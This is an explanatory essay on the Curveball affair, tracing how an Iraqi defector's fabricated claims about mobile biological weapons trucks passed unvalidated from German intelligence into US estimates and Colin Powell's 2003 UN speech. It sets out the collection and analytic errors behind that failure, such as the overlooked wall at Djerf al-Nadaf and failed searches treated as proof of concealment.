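# Curveball: how an unverified informant's claims became the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants

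## Who Curveball was and what he claimed

Curveball was the codename of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who flew to Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum. From January 2000 he told German intelligence officers that Iraq was building biological weapons factories on trucks, and that he had helped assemble one. The Germans passed his account to the United States, where it became the main basis for the intelligence agencies' judgment in October 2002 that Iraq had biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's account to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, about six weeks before the invasion.

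Iraq had no mobile germ factories, and the team that searched the country after the invasion found no direct evidence of biological work for military purposes after 1996. Janabi admitted to the Guardian in 2011 that he had made the story up, RFE/RL reported.

Curveball's lie deserves a long account because it spread so far among officials who were apparently trying to get the answer right. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to study the failure. In the covering letter to its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It also found no indication that they had distorted the evidence. Officials had told the president what they believed. The question is how they came to believe a man whom only one American official had met before the war, and whose background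 no American agency had established.

### The agencies

Janabi's reports were human intelligence (HUMINT), information that comes from people rather than from satellite images or intercepted signals. They reached Washington through a liaison service, a foreign intelligence service that shares what it collects. The official American reports black out the service's name or avoid using it. For example, when the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2006) quoted a CIA cable about Curveball, it replaced the name with a bracketed phrase about a foreign liaison service.

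Five senior officials of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), spoke openly of Curveball as their source when Bob Drogin and John Goetz interviewed them for the Los Angeles Times article *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (2005). Prados (2007) named both the BND and the man himself in *The Record on Curveball*, a guide to the declassified documents. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* had broadcast his identity the night before.

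The Defense HUMINT Service, part of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), was the first American agency to receive the BND's summaries. It passed them on to the other agencies in almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Two parts of the CIA had a stake in the reporting. The Directorate of Operations recruits and handles spies, so its officers know a good deal about how sources behave and why they lie. The CIA's analysts judge what the reports mean, and mostly do not meet sources. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons questions, vouched for Curveball's reporting.

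The agencies delivered their joint view in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, says an NIE is supposed to be the whole intelligence community's most authoritative assessment of a subject. The NIE most relevant to Curveball is the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, which Congress received days before it voted to authorise force.

Two bodies outside this chain investigated Iraq's weapons. UNSCOM, the United Nations Special Commission, inspected weapons sites from 1991 until 1998. The Iraq Survey Group, which the CIA led, searched the country from June 2003 and established most of what is now known about which weapons Iraq had.

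### From asylum seeker to informant

Janabi was about thirty when he landed in Munich on a tourist visa. He first told immigration officials that he had embezzled money from the Iraqi government and faced prison or worse if they sent him home. The Germans put him in Zirndorf, a refugee centre near Nuremberg, where many other Iraqis were also waiting to learn whether they could stay. There he changed his story and said that he had led a team that equipped trucks to brew germs.

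His situation in Germany gave him a reason to make such claims. According to the Los Angeles Times, Germany offered Iraqi refugees the most generous benefits in Europe, and several hundred arrived every month, few of them with useful information. Exaggeration was common, and the interviewers knew it. A former DIA official who helped question about fifty Iraqi émigrés in Germany recalled them as "adept at feeding us what we wanted to hear".

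The BND nevertheless took him seriously, assigning two case officers and a team of chemists, biologists and other experts, who questioned him until September 2001. His codename came from the DIA's base in Munich, which used "ball" for sources on weapons (an earlier informant in Germany had been Matchball). CIA officials later concluded that he had simply wanted a German visa. Janabi said in 2011 that he had wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Both motives may have played a part, but the order of events makes the visa the likelier one. He mentioned the weapons only after he had joined the asylum queue at Zirndorf, and he largely stopped cooperating in 2001, once he had asylum. According to The Week's *Exposed*, he spent several years as a paid informant, had a home in Karlsruhe and, in 2008, received German citizenship along with his family.

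He studied chemical engineering at Baghdad University and finished last in his class, though he claimed to have finished first. In 1994 he became a trainee at the Chemical Engineering and Design Center in Baghdad. He lost that job in 1995, the year he said the secret work began.

### What he told the Germans

Curveball told the BND that Iraq's Military Industrial Commission, headed by Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, had recruited him straight from university. He said he went to work in 1995 for Rihab Taha, a British-trained microbiologist who had run Iraq's biological weapons programme with Kamil before the 1991 Gulf War. He claimed that Taha's team was planning vehicles that could produce germs and evade inspectors, with a programme to raise crop yields as cover.

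According to the American reports of his debriefings, Curveball claimed that there were seven of these mobile plants and that one had been producing since 1997. He named six sites across Iraq, from Numaniyah in the south to Tikrit in the north. He said the hub was Djerf al-Nadaf, a run-down group of warehouses about ten miles southeast of Baghdad, and that he had helped to assemble a truck-mounted unit there in July 1997. He helped the Germans build a scale model of the site, which showed a two-storey building where the vehicles were hidden, with entrances at both ends so that they could drive in one side and out the other. He sketched how the system worked, gave dimensions and temperature ranges for the equipment, and identified more than a dozen colleagues. He also said that an accident at Djerf al-Nadaf had killed 12 technicians in 1998.

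Accounts differ on how much of this Curveball claimed to have seen himself. BND officials interviewed by Drogin and Goetz insisted that he had claimed little firsthand knowledge. By their account, he said he had visited only Djerf al-Nadaf and knew of the other sites secondhand. He said he had tested equipment but had never seen it produce a germ and could not say which germ it was for. He had only "heard rumors" of the accident. However, *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's report, records that in May 2000 a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA met Curveball to evaluate his claim that he had been present at the accident. The eyewitness version was therefore already circulating in Washington within a few months of the first debriefings.

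The German officials were speaking in 2005, after the story had collapsed, and had good reason to distance themselves from it, so their word alone should not settle the matter. David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, read the CIA's file on Curveball and also found that Curveball had never seen anyone make a biological agent. The officials' account of the accident has no similar support from someone who read the file, and Curveball may have described the accident differently on different days.

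### Why the story was believable

Curveball, a trainee engineer, persuaded the American government that Iraq had a fleet of trucks for making biological weapons. His story was easier to believe because Iraq had once before built a large biological weapons programme and hidden it from the same agencies.

Before the 1991 war those agencies judged that Iraq was developing several agents, including anthrax and botulinum toxin, and might have made up to 1,000 litres. They learned little more in the four years after the war, while Iraq denied having had any offensive programme. In early 1995 UNSCOM's inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that in 1988 Iraq had imported growth media, the nutrients for growing bacteria, in quantities it had no civilian use for. After Hussein Kamil defected that August, Iraq admitted to 30,165 litres of agent, about thirty times the top of the American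 estimate. It also admitted that it had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin, a poison that comes from mould.

Even this admission may have been incomplete, because a man who had worked in the programme told the Iraq Survey Group (2004) that Iraq had produced much more anthrax than it ever declared. After the 1991 war, the agencies also discovered that Iraq had come much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought. An analyst who had lived through all this had good reason to distrust both Iraqi denials and reassuring estimates.

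The analysts did not know that the weapons were gone. In 1991 Saddam Hussein ordered Kamil to destroy the stocks of biological agent in secret, because UNSCOM's inspections were more intrusive than he had expected. Iraq kept its production plant at Al Hakam and lied about it until 1995, and UNSCOM supervised the plant's destruction in 1996. The Iraq Survey Group later judged that this effectively ended Iraq's large-scale ambitions for biological weapons. But the regime had destroyed its stocks with no outsiders watching and could not document that it had destroyed everything. When Iraqi officials finally told the truth about this, they had little evidence to support it and a long record of lying.

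In 1992 a UN inspector speculated in a memo that Iraq might be making germs in mobile plants to escape detection. American U-2 spy planes looked for suspicious vehicles, and inspectors raided parking lots. In 1994, acting on a tip from Israeli intelligence, inspectors stopped some red-and-white trucks in Baghdad marked as belonging to an ice cream company and found ice cream in them. Iraq denied ever having had mobile plants, but it had also denied the rest of its biological weapons programme. Inspectors had been hunting for such plants for seven years when an engineer arrived in Germany in 1999 and described mobile plants under Kamil and Taha.

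Curveball also came forward when American intelligence agencies had almost no other information about Iraq's weapons programmes. The inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the United States had no embassy there, and the CIA had no Iraqi spies with access to the programmes. After the inspectors left, the agencies acknowledged that they had no reliable intelligence of renewed production, but assessed that Iraq would probably expand its biological work without inspections. This was a guess based on Iraq's past behaviour, though the WMD Commission thought it a reasonable starting point. Curveball offered the missing details of a place, a date and people's names.

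### The man and the statement

This history made it more likely that Iraq had some hidden programme, but it did very little to show that Rafid al-Janabi had worked in one. Much of what went wrong later came from treating evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second.

Information credibility is how likely a statement is to be true, given everything else one knows. Source reliability is how far one can trust the person, regardless of what he is saying now. An honest official with a perfect record may still pass on a false rumour, and a habitual liar may report a real factory. Judging reliability requires source validation, which means finding out who the source is, whether he had the access he claims, what he wants and who controls him. Validating Curveball meant finding out, among other things, whether he was still employed at the design centre in 1997.

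His account seemed credible because it fitted Iraq's past, the inspectors' suspicions and what engineers thought feasible. Many of its details were also true. The Iraq Survey Group questioned more than sixty people with possible links to the story. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, many of them confirmed parts of what he had said about staff and about the legitimate projects he had called a cover. None of them supported his claim about germ trucks. This is what one would expect from a man who had worked at the centre for a while, since he could name colleagues and describe ordinary projects without inventing anything. Confirming those details showed analysts only that he had been near the centre, which was not in doubt.

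The October 2002 estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". *Case Study* concludes that the word apparently referred only to the technical plausibility of his reports, but that a lay reader would have taken it as a judgment on the man.

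## How the reports reached Washington with no check on the source

American analysts had been reading Curveball's reports for more than two and a half years when the October 2002 estimate called him "credible", but no American agency had tried to establish who he was. The agency that received the reports thought this was the analysts' job, but the analysts had no access to him or to the people who questioned him.

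### From the debriefing room to the CIA

BND officers usually questioned Curveball in Arabic through a translator, though he sometimes spoke English and, as he learned it, German. According to the Los Angeles Times, the BND summarised the interviews in German and sent the summaries to British intelligence and to Munich House, the DIA's local base. The Americans there translated the German into English and wrote their own summaries for the Defense HUMINT Service in Clarendon, Virginia, which passed the reports to WINPAC at CIA headquarters. A CIA analyst might therefore read even something Curveball had said in English as an English summary of a German summary.

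A CIA analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee, which published its first report on the pre-war intelligence in 2004, that this process had led to some misunderstandings. Robin Butler, who headed the British inquiry into pre-war intelligence, said that the BND's reports to London were also incomplete. Curveball had spoken only of trucks producing a liquid slurry, which was unsuitable for bombs or warheads. Without that detail, the British assumed that the trucks could make weapons-grade agents such as anthrax spores. They could not have noticed the omission without seeing the original interview.

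WINPAC then added its own material. CIA artists turned Curveball's crude sketches into detailed drawings, an independent laboratory helped evaluate the data, and satellites photographed the sites he had named. A former senior CIA official complained that analysts were studying artists' drawings based on descriptions from "a guy we couldn't talk to". The drawings must have looked more authoritative than the sketches, but they were still based on Curveball's account.

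The WMD Commission counted almost 100 reports on mobile plants, or about one a week. The Senate committee received 112 reports from the debriefings, a higher number perhaps because some of them dealt with other subjects. All of these reports came from one informant, so their number did not make his claims better supported.

### Why no American could question him

The DIA listed an Iraqi source as "red" if American officers could interview him and "blue" if they could not. Curveball was listed as blue. The BND said that he hated Americans and would refuse to speak to them. It also told American officials several times that he spoke no English.

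In May 2000 the BND let an American official see Curveball, the only one to meet him before the war. The official was a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA and, according to the Los Angeles Times, a doctor. He came to take blood to test for antibodies, which might show whether the accident Curveball described had exposed him to a biological agent, or whether he had been vaccinated against one. The BND introduced the doctor as a German. He was not fluent in the language, so he kept quiet and apparently asked Curveball nothing.

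The blood test was inconclusive, but the doctor heard Curveball speak excellent English to other people in the room. The doctor may have overrated his English, since Curveball had applied for asylum six months earlier in Arabic and halting English. Still, the BND's claim that he spoke no English was plainly false, and it was strange because he gave part of his debriefings in English. This gave the Americans reason to doubt the BND's explanation of why they could not meet him, though it did not show that he was lying about the trucks.

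The doctor also noticed that Curveball smelled of liquor early in the morning and seemed to have a terrible hangover, though German officials later denied that he had a drinking problem. The doctor talked to the German case officer too, and thought he had "fallen in love with his asset" and believed every word of the story, but the doctor admitted that this was only his opinion. He shared his impressions informally with CIA officials, and WINPAC's analysts knew that he suspected alcoholism, but he did not set out his concerns in an e-mail until February 2003.

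American officials could not meet Curveball. They also could not meet regularly with his debriefers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*, published in July 2004, so they had to judge him from written reports.

The BND may have had ordinary reasons for all this. Intelligence services guard their sources closely, and a former CIA operations officer said of the Germans' refusal, "We would never let them see one of ours." The BND had also complained since the Cold War that the CIA treated it as a second-class agency. Janabi later accused the BND, in DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel report*, of breaking an agreement not to give his information to other countries. If the BND made such a promise, it would also have wanted to hide from him that an American was in the room. However, the only evidence for the promise is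 Janabi's own account, and he has admitted lying.

The CIA pressed hard for access to Curveball only in the autumn of 2002, when his reports were already central to the case against Iraq. The BND agreed to let the CIA send written questions. That December the BND refused another request for a meeting, but allowed the United States to use Curveball's information in public as long as it protected him. The WMD Commission concluded that American intelligence leaders should have pushed harder, even if doing so significantly damaged relations with the Germans.

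### The "conduit" position

A Defense HUMINT official told the commission that the service considered itself just a "conduit" for Curveball's reporting, with no responsibility for vetting him. The service believed that validation was entirely the analysts' job, and that a source was validated if they found his information credible.

But analysts can do only part of the checking. They can ask whether a source contradicts himself, whether the equipment he describes would function, and whether a person with the access he claims would know such things. The last question takes the claimed access for granted. Curveball's knowledge of pumps and tanks was consistent with his story that he had designed equipment for germ trucks, but a chemical engineer who had never been near one could have known the same things. Janabi made this point himself when he told The Guardian (2011) that the Germans had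 asked him about filtration pumps, and that "any engineer who studied in this field" could have answered.

Defense HUMINT's position therefore meant that a source counted as reliable if his story was plausible. The commission called the service's failure even to attempt validation "a major failure in operational tradecraft", and *Case Study* says the Defense Department's collectors had "abdicated their responsibility". The Senate committee found that they had limited themselves to a largely administrative role, translating reports and passing them along.

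Defense HUMINT paid little attention to what the reports contained. Analysts at its parent agency, the DIA, wrote in an evaluation that Curveball's reporting seemed to be "of major significance" but was compromised by inconsistencies, and they gave guidance on these. When the Senate committee asked the Defense HUMINT officer responsible for the reports about the evaluation, he did not remember it and could not say whether anyone had raised the analysts' concerns.

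In December 2003 the same officer wrote in an assessment for the committee that Curveball was not a biological weapons expert and had never claimed that his project made biological agents. The committee pointed out that this seemed to contradict the basis of the American case. Several weeks later Defense HUMINT issued a correction describing Curveball as the project manager, with intimate knowledge of the mobile programme. The officer said he had misread some of the reports in his haste.

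The officer, the person in the American system best placed to know what Curveball had claimed, gave the committee two incompatible answers within weeks. His first answer is surprisingly close to the account BND officials gave in 2005. He may have given a fair summary of what Curveball told the Germans by accident, or he may have been careless.

Defense HUMINT also resented others' attempts to check the source. On February 11, 2003, CIA operations officers wrote to the service that they were concerned nobody had vetted Curveball. The division chief who received the message told a subordinate he was "shocked" by the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable. The reply, sent to the CIA by mistake, said the agency was "up to their old tricks".

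### What could be checked without meeting him

The commission accepted that validation is harder when another service controls the source, but it did not excuse Defense HUMINT, because the CIA's Directorate of Operations routinely tries to assess sources it cannot meet. It said the officers who collect the information should try to confirm that a source has the access he claims, test his reliability and motives, and make sure no hostile service controls him.

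Much of this could have been done without Curveball's cooperation. To test his access, for instance, someone could have looked for a former colleague outside Iraq and asked when Curveball had left the design centre. The BND did find such a person. Janabi told The Guardian that in mid-2000 German officers travelled to a Gulf city, apparently Dubai, to see Bassil Latif, his former boss at the Military Industries Commission. Latif strongly denied that there were any germ trucks or that 12 people had died in an accident at a secret plant. The Germans then confronted Janabi with these denials.

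Latif's denial was weak evidence by itself. He had worked for the organisation that Curveball accused of running the programme, and he might well have denied a real one. But The Guardian learned separately that British intelligence officials attended the meeting because Curveball had claimed that Latif's son, a student in Britain, was buying weapons for Saddam Hussein. Outsiders could test this claim without relying on Curveball's word or Latif's, and it proved false.

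The Los Angeles Times reported that neither the DIA nor the BND tried to check Curveball's background before sending out his reports. This is compatible with the Latif meeting, because the first reports went out in January 2000, months before it. The reports continued for more than a year after the meeting. The WMD Commission's list of early warnings does not include Latif, which suggests that neither the Germans nor the British told Washington about him.

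Intelligence officers could also have investigated Curveball's motive. According to a series in the German magazine Der Spiegel, quoted in The American Prospect, one rumour among the Iraqis at the Zirndorf camp was that an easy way out led through the BND's branch office, just outside the gates. An officer who knew this would have wanted to compare what Curveball said before and after he heard the rumour.

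American and German officials did make some effort to find out whether someone else was directing Curveball. He had mentioned that his brother once worked as a bodyguard for Ahmad Chalabi, an Iraqi exile leader, and they feared that Chalabi had coached Curveball. They found no evidence that he had.

The simplest check was to ask for the transcripts of Curveball's interviews. An analyst could have used them to see what he volunteered, what his questioners suggested to him, and how his story changed. The CIA was still trying to get transcripts from the BND in the last week of January 2003, three years after the first report.

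### What collectors had instructions to ask

American intelligence agencies guide their collectors with national HUMINT collection directives, which list questions to explore with suitable sources. The Senate committee reviewed the directives on Iraq's weapons from the years before the war. All of them were based on the presumption that Iraq had active programmes. They included questions about matters such as the extent of those programmes, but not about whether Iraq had the weapons at all.

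Such a list favours sources who describe a weapons plant, because a source who has seen no sign of one seems to have nothing to report. A former manager in the CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons told the committee that, in retrospect, the agency had tended to dismiss people who denied the programmes existed, on the grounds that they were repeating the Iraqi party line. Latif would have been one of these people.

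The directives help to explain why the Americans showed so little interest in finding people who might contradict Curveball. They cannot explain what the BND asked him, because they were for American collectors.

### What the Germans knew and what they passed on

The BND had more reason for doubt than anyone else. Its officers saw Curveball, who had been charming and eager, become moody and confuse places and dates. After he received asylum, he refused to meet them for days and then weeks at a time, and he increasingly asked for money. In early 2001 a BND official complained to the CIA's Berlin station chief that Curveball was "out of control" and that the BND could not find him. The CIA shared this with WINPAC's analysts but not with those at other agencies.

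The BND had also interviewed Hussein Kamil, who Curveball said headed the programme. According to the Der Spiegel series, Kamil said there was "nothing, absolutely nothing left at all". Curveball said the work on trucks began in 1995, the year Kamil defected, so Kamil's statement did not directly refute his account, but it was still a reason to question Curveball more closely.

It is harder to establish what the BND told its partners. A senior German official said in 2005, "We made clear we could not verify the things he said." A CIA cable of January 27, 2003 partly supports him. In it, the agency's station reported that the service had been unable to verify the reporting. But according to a CIA memorandum of December 2002, a foreign service, probably the BND, hosted a meeting in 2001 at which all the services present judged the core of Curveball's reporting "reliable". The BND continued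 to back Curveball officially even after its representative in Washington privately called him a likely fabricator in the autumn of 2002.

These statements are compatible, because a service may believe a source it cannot verify. But a partner who hears both is likely to remember the endorsement. The Americans had not questioned Curveball themselves and took reassurance from the Germans' confidence in him. BND officials said the Americans, in turn, told them many times that three or four other sources confirmed his story, so the Germans could also be reassured by evidence they had not seen.

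The BND had a good reason to protect Curveball's identity, since his parents and wife were in Baghdad. It moved him twice because it feared for his life. It also gave him a furnished flat and a stipend large enough to live on without working, and in 2005 it threatened to take these away if he met reporters. By then the Iraqi regime had fallen, so the BND seems more likely to have been trying to avoid embarrassment than to protect his family.

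Deutsche Welle's *Curveball Affair* (2008) raised the possibility that Germany had opposed the war in public while placating Washington behind the scenes. This cannot explain why the BND began sharing the reports in January 2000, a year before George W. Bush took office. The suspicion is more reasonable for the BND's decision in December 2002 to let the Americans publicly use claims it had been unable to confirm.

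August Hanning, the former head of the BND, blamed Washington. The Local reported that he told a German newspaper the Bush administration had presented unconfirmed reports as fact and "misused the BND to start the Iraq War". The writer Hans Kundnani (2011) argues that Germany was partly responsible because it inadvertently strengthened the American case by refusing direct access to Curveball, though he thinks the United States would have gone to war anyway. A reader objected that the CIA had never wanted to interview Curveball, because distance gave it deniability. The CIA's repeated requests for access in late 2002 count against this, but they do not excuse the previous two years, when Defense HUMINT sent out report after report without asking the BND for evidence that Curveball was who he said he was.

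## How analysts judged the story by its content

The CIA's weapons analysts at WINPAC could not question Curveball, so when his first reports arrived in early 2000, they compared them with earlier intelligence, including satellite images, and concluded that the reports were plausible. Prados suggests that WINPAC shared the Defense Department's view that a source was sound if his information fitted other intelligence.

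On December 20, 2002, an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, drafted a memorandum on why the agencies believed Curveball. The WMD Commission reprinted its five reasons. According to the memorandum, Curveball's reports were detailed and technical, and technical intelligence had confirmed that buildings he described existed. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation", and American contractors had reproduced his design, and it worked. The fifth reason was that another Iraqi émigré had reported a mobile plant. He withdrew that claim in October 2003.

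A fact in Curveball's account supports his story only if a man who had built mobile weapons plants would be more likely to report it than a man who had made them up. The analysts needed to compare Curveball with a fabricator who was a chemical engineer, had worked at the Chemical Engineering and Design Center until 1995, knew its staff and some of its sites, and could look up the rest, rather than with a refugee who knew nothing about the subject.

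In December 2002, before the war, Margaret Henoch, a CIA operations manager whose region included Germany, wrote in an e-mail that Curveball "had some access to some of this information". She added that he had been more helpful when he needed help with resettlement, possibly because he was then "embellishing, a bit".

### Technical detail

Curveball gave the Germans details on everything from production processes to methods of concealment, according to *CURVEBALL Background* (2005), a memorandum from the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The WINPAC analyst who defended him in December 2002 argued that his information was reliable partly because it was so detailed and technically accurate.

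The detail in Curveball's reports impressed even people who distrusted him. In an April 2002 message, British intelligence told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but that it was inclined to believe a significant part of his reporting because of his technical descriptions.

This was reasonable up to a point, since a refugee with no training could hardly have answered questions from chemists and biologists for twenty months without giving himself away. But the design centre offered other ways to learn about such equipment. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) found that the centre's engineers had worked on two real projects. One was a set of production lines at Al Hakam for single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. This project was the cover for the biological weapons plant there, and its equipment could also have made biological agents. The other was ten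 plants for sorting seed and treating it with fungicide, which Hussein Kamil had ordered in 1994.

The investigators established that Curveball had access to both the seed project and Iraq's biological weapons programme, though they had doubts about where he was and what he did after 1995. He had therefore worked among people who knew how to design fermenters. The designers of the seed plants had considered a mobile version before they settled on fixed ones, so Curveball might well have heard colleagues talk about putting processing equipment on wheels for a purpose unrelated to germs. There is no proof that he got the idea this way, but CIA officials later told the Los Angeles Times that his story mixed facts, internet research and what his former co-workers called "water cooler gossip".

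His account also had large gaps, such as which microbe the trucks were for. The Los Angeles Times reported that these gaps helped persuade analysts. A BND analyst said that if Curveball had claimed to be an expert on biological weapons, or to know about other secret programmes, "It would be easier to assume he was lying."

Analysts counted both what Curveball knew and what he did not know in his favour, although his training as a chemical engineer explained both. Treating the gaps in his knowledge as a sign of honesty made some sense, because swindlers often claim too much.

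### Whether the trucks would work

The memorandum described the engineering test in one line: "Confirmation/replication of the described design by U.S. contractors (it works)". A reader would assume that the contractors had built a mobile plant and produced material in it.

Leitenberg (2006) concluded in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* that the contractors had apparently made only drawings. Graphic artists at the research company Battelle drew a set of three vehicles under a CIA contract. Nobody seems to have built a mock-up or produced a biological agent, or even a harmless substitute. The CIA put the drawings in one of President Bush's daily intelligence briefs, and Colin Powell later showed them to the UN Security Council.

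McLaughlin gave a more careful version in April 2005, when he wrote that an independent laboratory had assessed Curveball's processes as "workable engineering designs". Leitenberg doubted that any laboratory was involved and thought that McLaughlin, too, was referring to the drawings. These findings are uncertain, because Leitenberg qualified most of them with "apparently" or "appears" and did not say how he had learned them. But they would explain why the memorandum contained no test results, such as how much agent the truck had produced.

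Accounts also differ on whose design the contractors drew. The Los Angeles Times reported that CIA artists had worked from Curveball's own sketches. Leitenberg concluded that the drawings followed specifications from CIA staff and the contractor, who had worked out what equipment such vehicles would need. If he is right, "it works" meant that the CIA's own idea of a mobile weapons plant was workable, which was not evidence that Curveball's account was true.

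Even if the contractors had built a truck to Curveball's specifications and it had worked perfectly, this would have shown only that he had described a possible machine. A feasibility test is a good way to catch a liar who lacks technical knowledge. If Curveball had described a fermenter on a trailer too small to hold it, the analysts would have had a reason to dismiss him. But a competent chemical engineer can describe equipment that would work, whether or not anyone has built it.

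In September 2001 the contractor SAIC began building a mock-up of a germ truck in Frederick, Maryland, under another CIA contract. Leitenberg thought it was almost certainly meant to train American special forces who might have to capture such a vehicle. He could not rule out that CIA officials who knew about the mock-up also found it reassuring. But it existed only because the government already believed in the trucks, so it was not further evidence for them.

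Analysts treated the trucks as real enough to calculate their output. According to the Los Angeles Times, they estimated the most that seven mobile plants could produce running nonstop for six months. In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies wrote that seven plants would need about 14 to 26 weeks to match what UNSCOM thought Iraq had produced before the Gulf War. But by the German account, Curveball had seen only one of the seven plants and had never seen it produce anything.

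The analysts' training may help explain why they put so much effort into the machinery. In a 2013 talk summarized by Patel, Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological weapons, argued that analysts look at these threats from a highly technical perspective, which limits what they consider. The handling of Curveball's story fits her argument, since the CIA paid contractors to draw the trucks, but no American agency found out before the war when Curveball had lost his job.

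### Satellite images of the buildings

Imagery analysts searched for the places Curveball had named, found what they took to be the right sites, and judged that the buildings could hold the mobile plants. A CIA analyst later told the Senate committee that finding agricultural sites where Curveball had said they would be "looked like more corroboration to us at the time".

These images showed that Curveball knew about real places. But the design centre's engineers had visited some of those places to install seed plants. At Djerf al-Nadaf, for instance, a tall building put up in 1994 held a genuine two-storey seed plant. Anyone who had worked on the seed project could have described the site. The memorandum's example was a building in Baghdad that housed administrative offices linked to weapons programmes, and an employee of a government design centre might easily have known about that too.

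Henoch said in December 2002 that the supposed confirmation showed only that Curveball had been to the location. WINPAC's analyst questioned in reply whether Henoch knew Curveball's reporting well enough to judge it. However, an e-mail Henoch drafted shortly before Powell's speech suggests that WINPAC had conceded much of Henoch's point. According to the e-mail, WINPAC said the information it could corroborate either was in published literature or consisted of images of places "that may not have been restricted".

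The size of the buildings was also weak evidence, because many ordinary warehouses are big enough for a trailer. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group examined a warehouse in Tikrit and a pesticide store at Suwayrah that were both large enough, and found no sign that either had held a mobile plant. Four warehouses at the most likely site near Numaniyah had enough floor space, but their doorways, which are much harder to measure from above than roofs, were too low for trailers of the kind Curveball had described.

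The CIA analyst also told the committee that the images contained no evidence of the trucks. In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies explained that Iraq had "most likely dispersed these units since the source defected". This was possible, and a satellite could not have seen a truck parked inside a warehouse. The missing trucks were therefore only weak evidence against Curveball. But if the satellites could not have seen the trucks, the images also could not confirm his main claim, that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants.

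### The theory that Iraq had gone mobile

Curveball said that Iraq had switched to mobile production in 1995 to evade inspectors. A WINPAC analyst told the commission that this was logical given other information. UN inspectors had suspected mobile plants for years and had some written evidence. In late 1995 investigators found two undated, handwritten notes on the letterhead of Iraq's military industrial organisation. The agencies took the notes as a sign that Iraq had been considering mobile fermentation in the mid-1990s.

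These notes were the best reason the memorandum gave, because they came from Iraq and did not depend on Curveball's word. They made it more likely that Iraq had tried to build mobile biological weapons plants, but they did not show that it had succeeded or that Curveball was telling the truth, since he claimed to have worked for the same organisation and could have picked up the idea there even if it never got beyond a few notes. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that without Curveball one could honestly say only that Iraq would want a mobile programme and was trying to get components for one.

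The same analyst said American specialists thought that biological weapons programmes around the world were moving from large factories with stockpiles to smaller plants that could also serve civilian purposes and start up when needed. News of a mobile programme was therefore "very appealing" to them, which the analyst described as "kind of like a built-in bias". Vogel (2008), in *‘Iraqi Winnebagos™ of death’*, similarly argues that "anticipatory assumptions" contributed to the flawed assessments of the trucks.

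It is sensible to believe a plausible story more readily than an implausible one, but a fabricator also tries to tell a plausible story. Curveball needed the Germans to take him seriously, and he had spent time near the people the inspectors suspected, so his story would probably have matched Western suspicions whether it was true or false.

The table compares the two explanations. The ratings are rough and rely partly on what investigators learned about the design centre after the war.

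| What analysts had | If Curveball had built germ trucks | If he had worked at the centre and read about the subject | How far it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical detail | Very likely | Likely | A little, in his favour |
| A design that engineers thought workable | Very likely | Likely | A little, in his favour |
| Real buildings at the sites he named | Almost certain | Very likely | Hardly at all |
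| A match with the theory that Iraq had gone mobile | Very likely | Very likely | Hardly at all |
| A wall across the trucks' route | Very unlikely | Quite possible | A lot, against him |

The evidence in the first two rows supports the story only slightly, even when combined, because it overlaps. Someone who can describe equipment accurately will usually describe equipment that works.

### The wall at Djerf al-Nadaf

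The wall in the last row stood at Djerf al-Nadaf, the only site where Curveball claimed to have worked on a truck. He had said vehicles entered the building at one end and left at the other. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across this route. According to the Los Angeles Times, the British said the images dated from 1997, when Curveball claimed to be working there, and that the wall clearly blocked trucks from entering or leaving.

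A WINPAC analyst told the commission that analysts "set that information aside" because they could not reconcile the wall with the rest of Curveball's account, which seemed plausible. This was a serious mistake. The rest of his account seemed plausible because of its detail, feasibility and fit, but a dishonest engineer could have given an account with the same qualities. The wall was better evidence of whether he was honest because it conflicted with his story.

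Analysts also suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive American intelligence. Iraq would have had to disguise the building at least two years before Curveball mentioned it in Germany, and move the wall whenever a truck needed to pass. A government hiding trucks from satellites might conceivably do this, but nobody seems to have had evidence that Iraq did.

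A more ordinary possible explanation was that somebody had mistaken which side of the building had the doors, since Curveball's descriptions had passed through several languages. Analysts could have checked this by asking the BND to show Curveball the image. They could also have checked the decoy theory by looking at images taken on other dates, since a temporary wall should be missing from some of them. The Iraq Survey Group later found block walls two metres high around three sides of the building and determined that they had been there by 1997. The CIA could not question Curveball about the wall in person until March 2004, when he was unable or unwilling to explain it.

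### Denial and deception

Intelligence officers call a country's efforts to hide its activities and plant false signs "denial and deception." The commission found that analysts repeatedly used the idea to explain away evidence that did not fit. For example, the second émigré said that Iraq was filling warheads at a mobile plant near Baghdad. When analysts could not find the plant in satellite images of the site he had named, they assumed that Iraq was hiding the work.

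Analysts also took the inspectors' failure to find mobile plants as a sign that the plants were hidden. The CIA wrote in a memorandum for a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". The commission remarked that the analysts seemed never to have considered that the searches might have failed because there was nothing to find.

The memorandum's reasoning works only for someone who already knows that the trucks exist, in which case years of failed searches do show that Iraq has hidden them well. For someone who is not sure, a failed search is no reason to believe in the trucks. If the inspectors had even a small chance of finding a truck, each failure should have made the trucks' existence slightly less likely. If Iraq's concealment was perfect, the inspectors would have found nothing whether or not there were any trucks, so the searches were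 not evidence either way.

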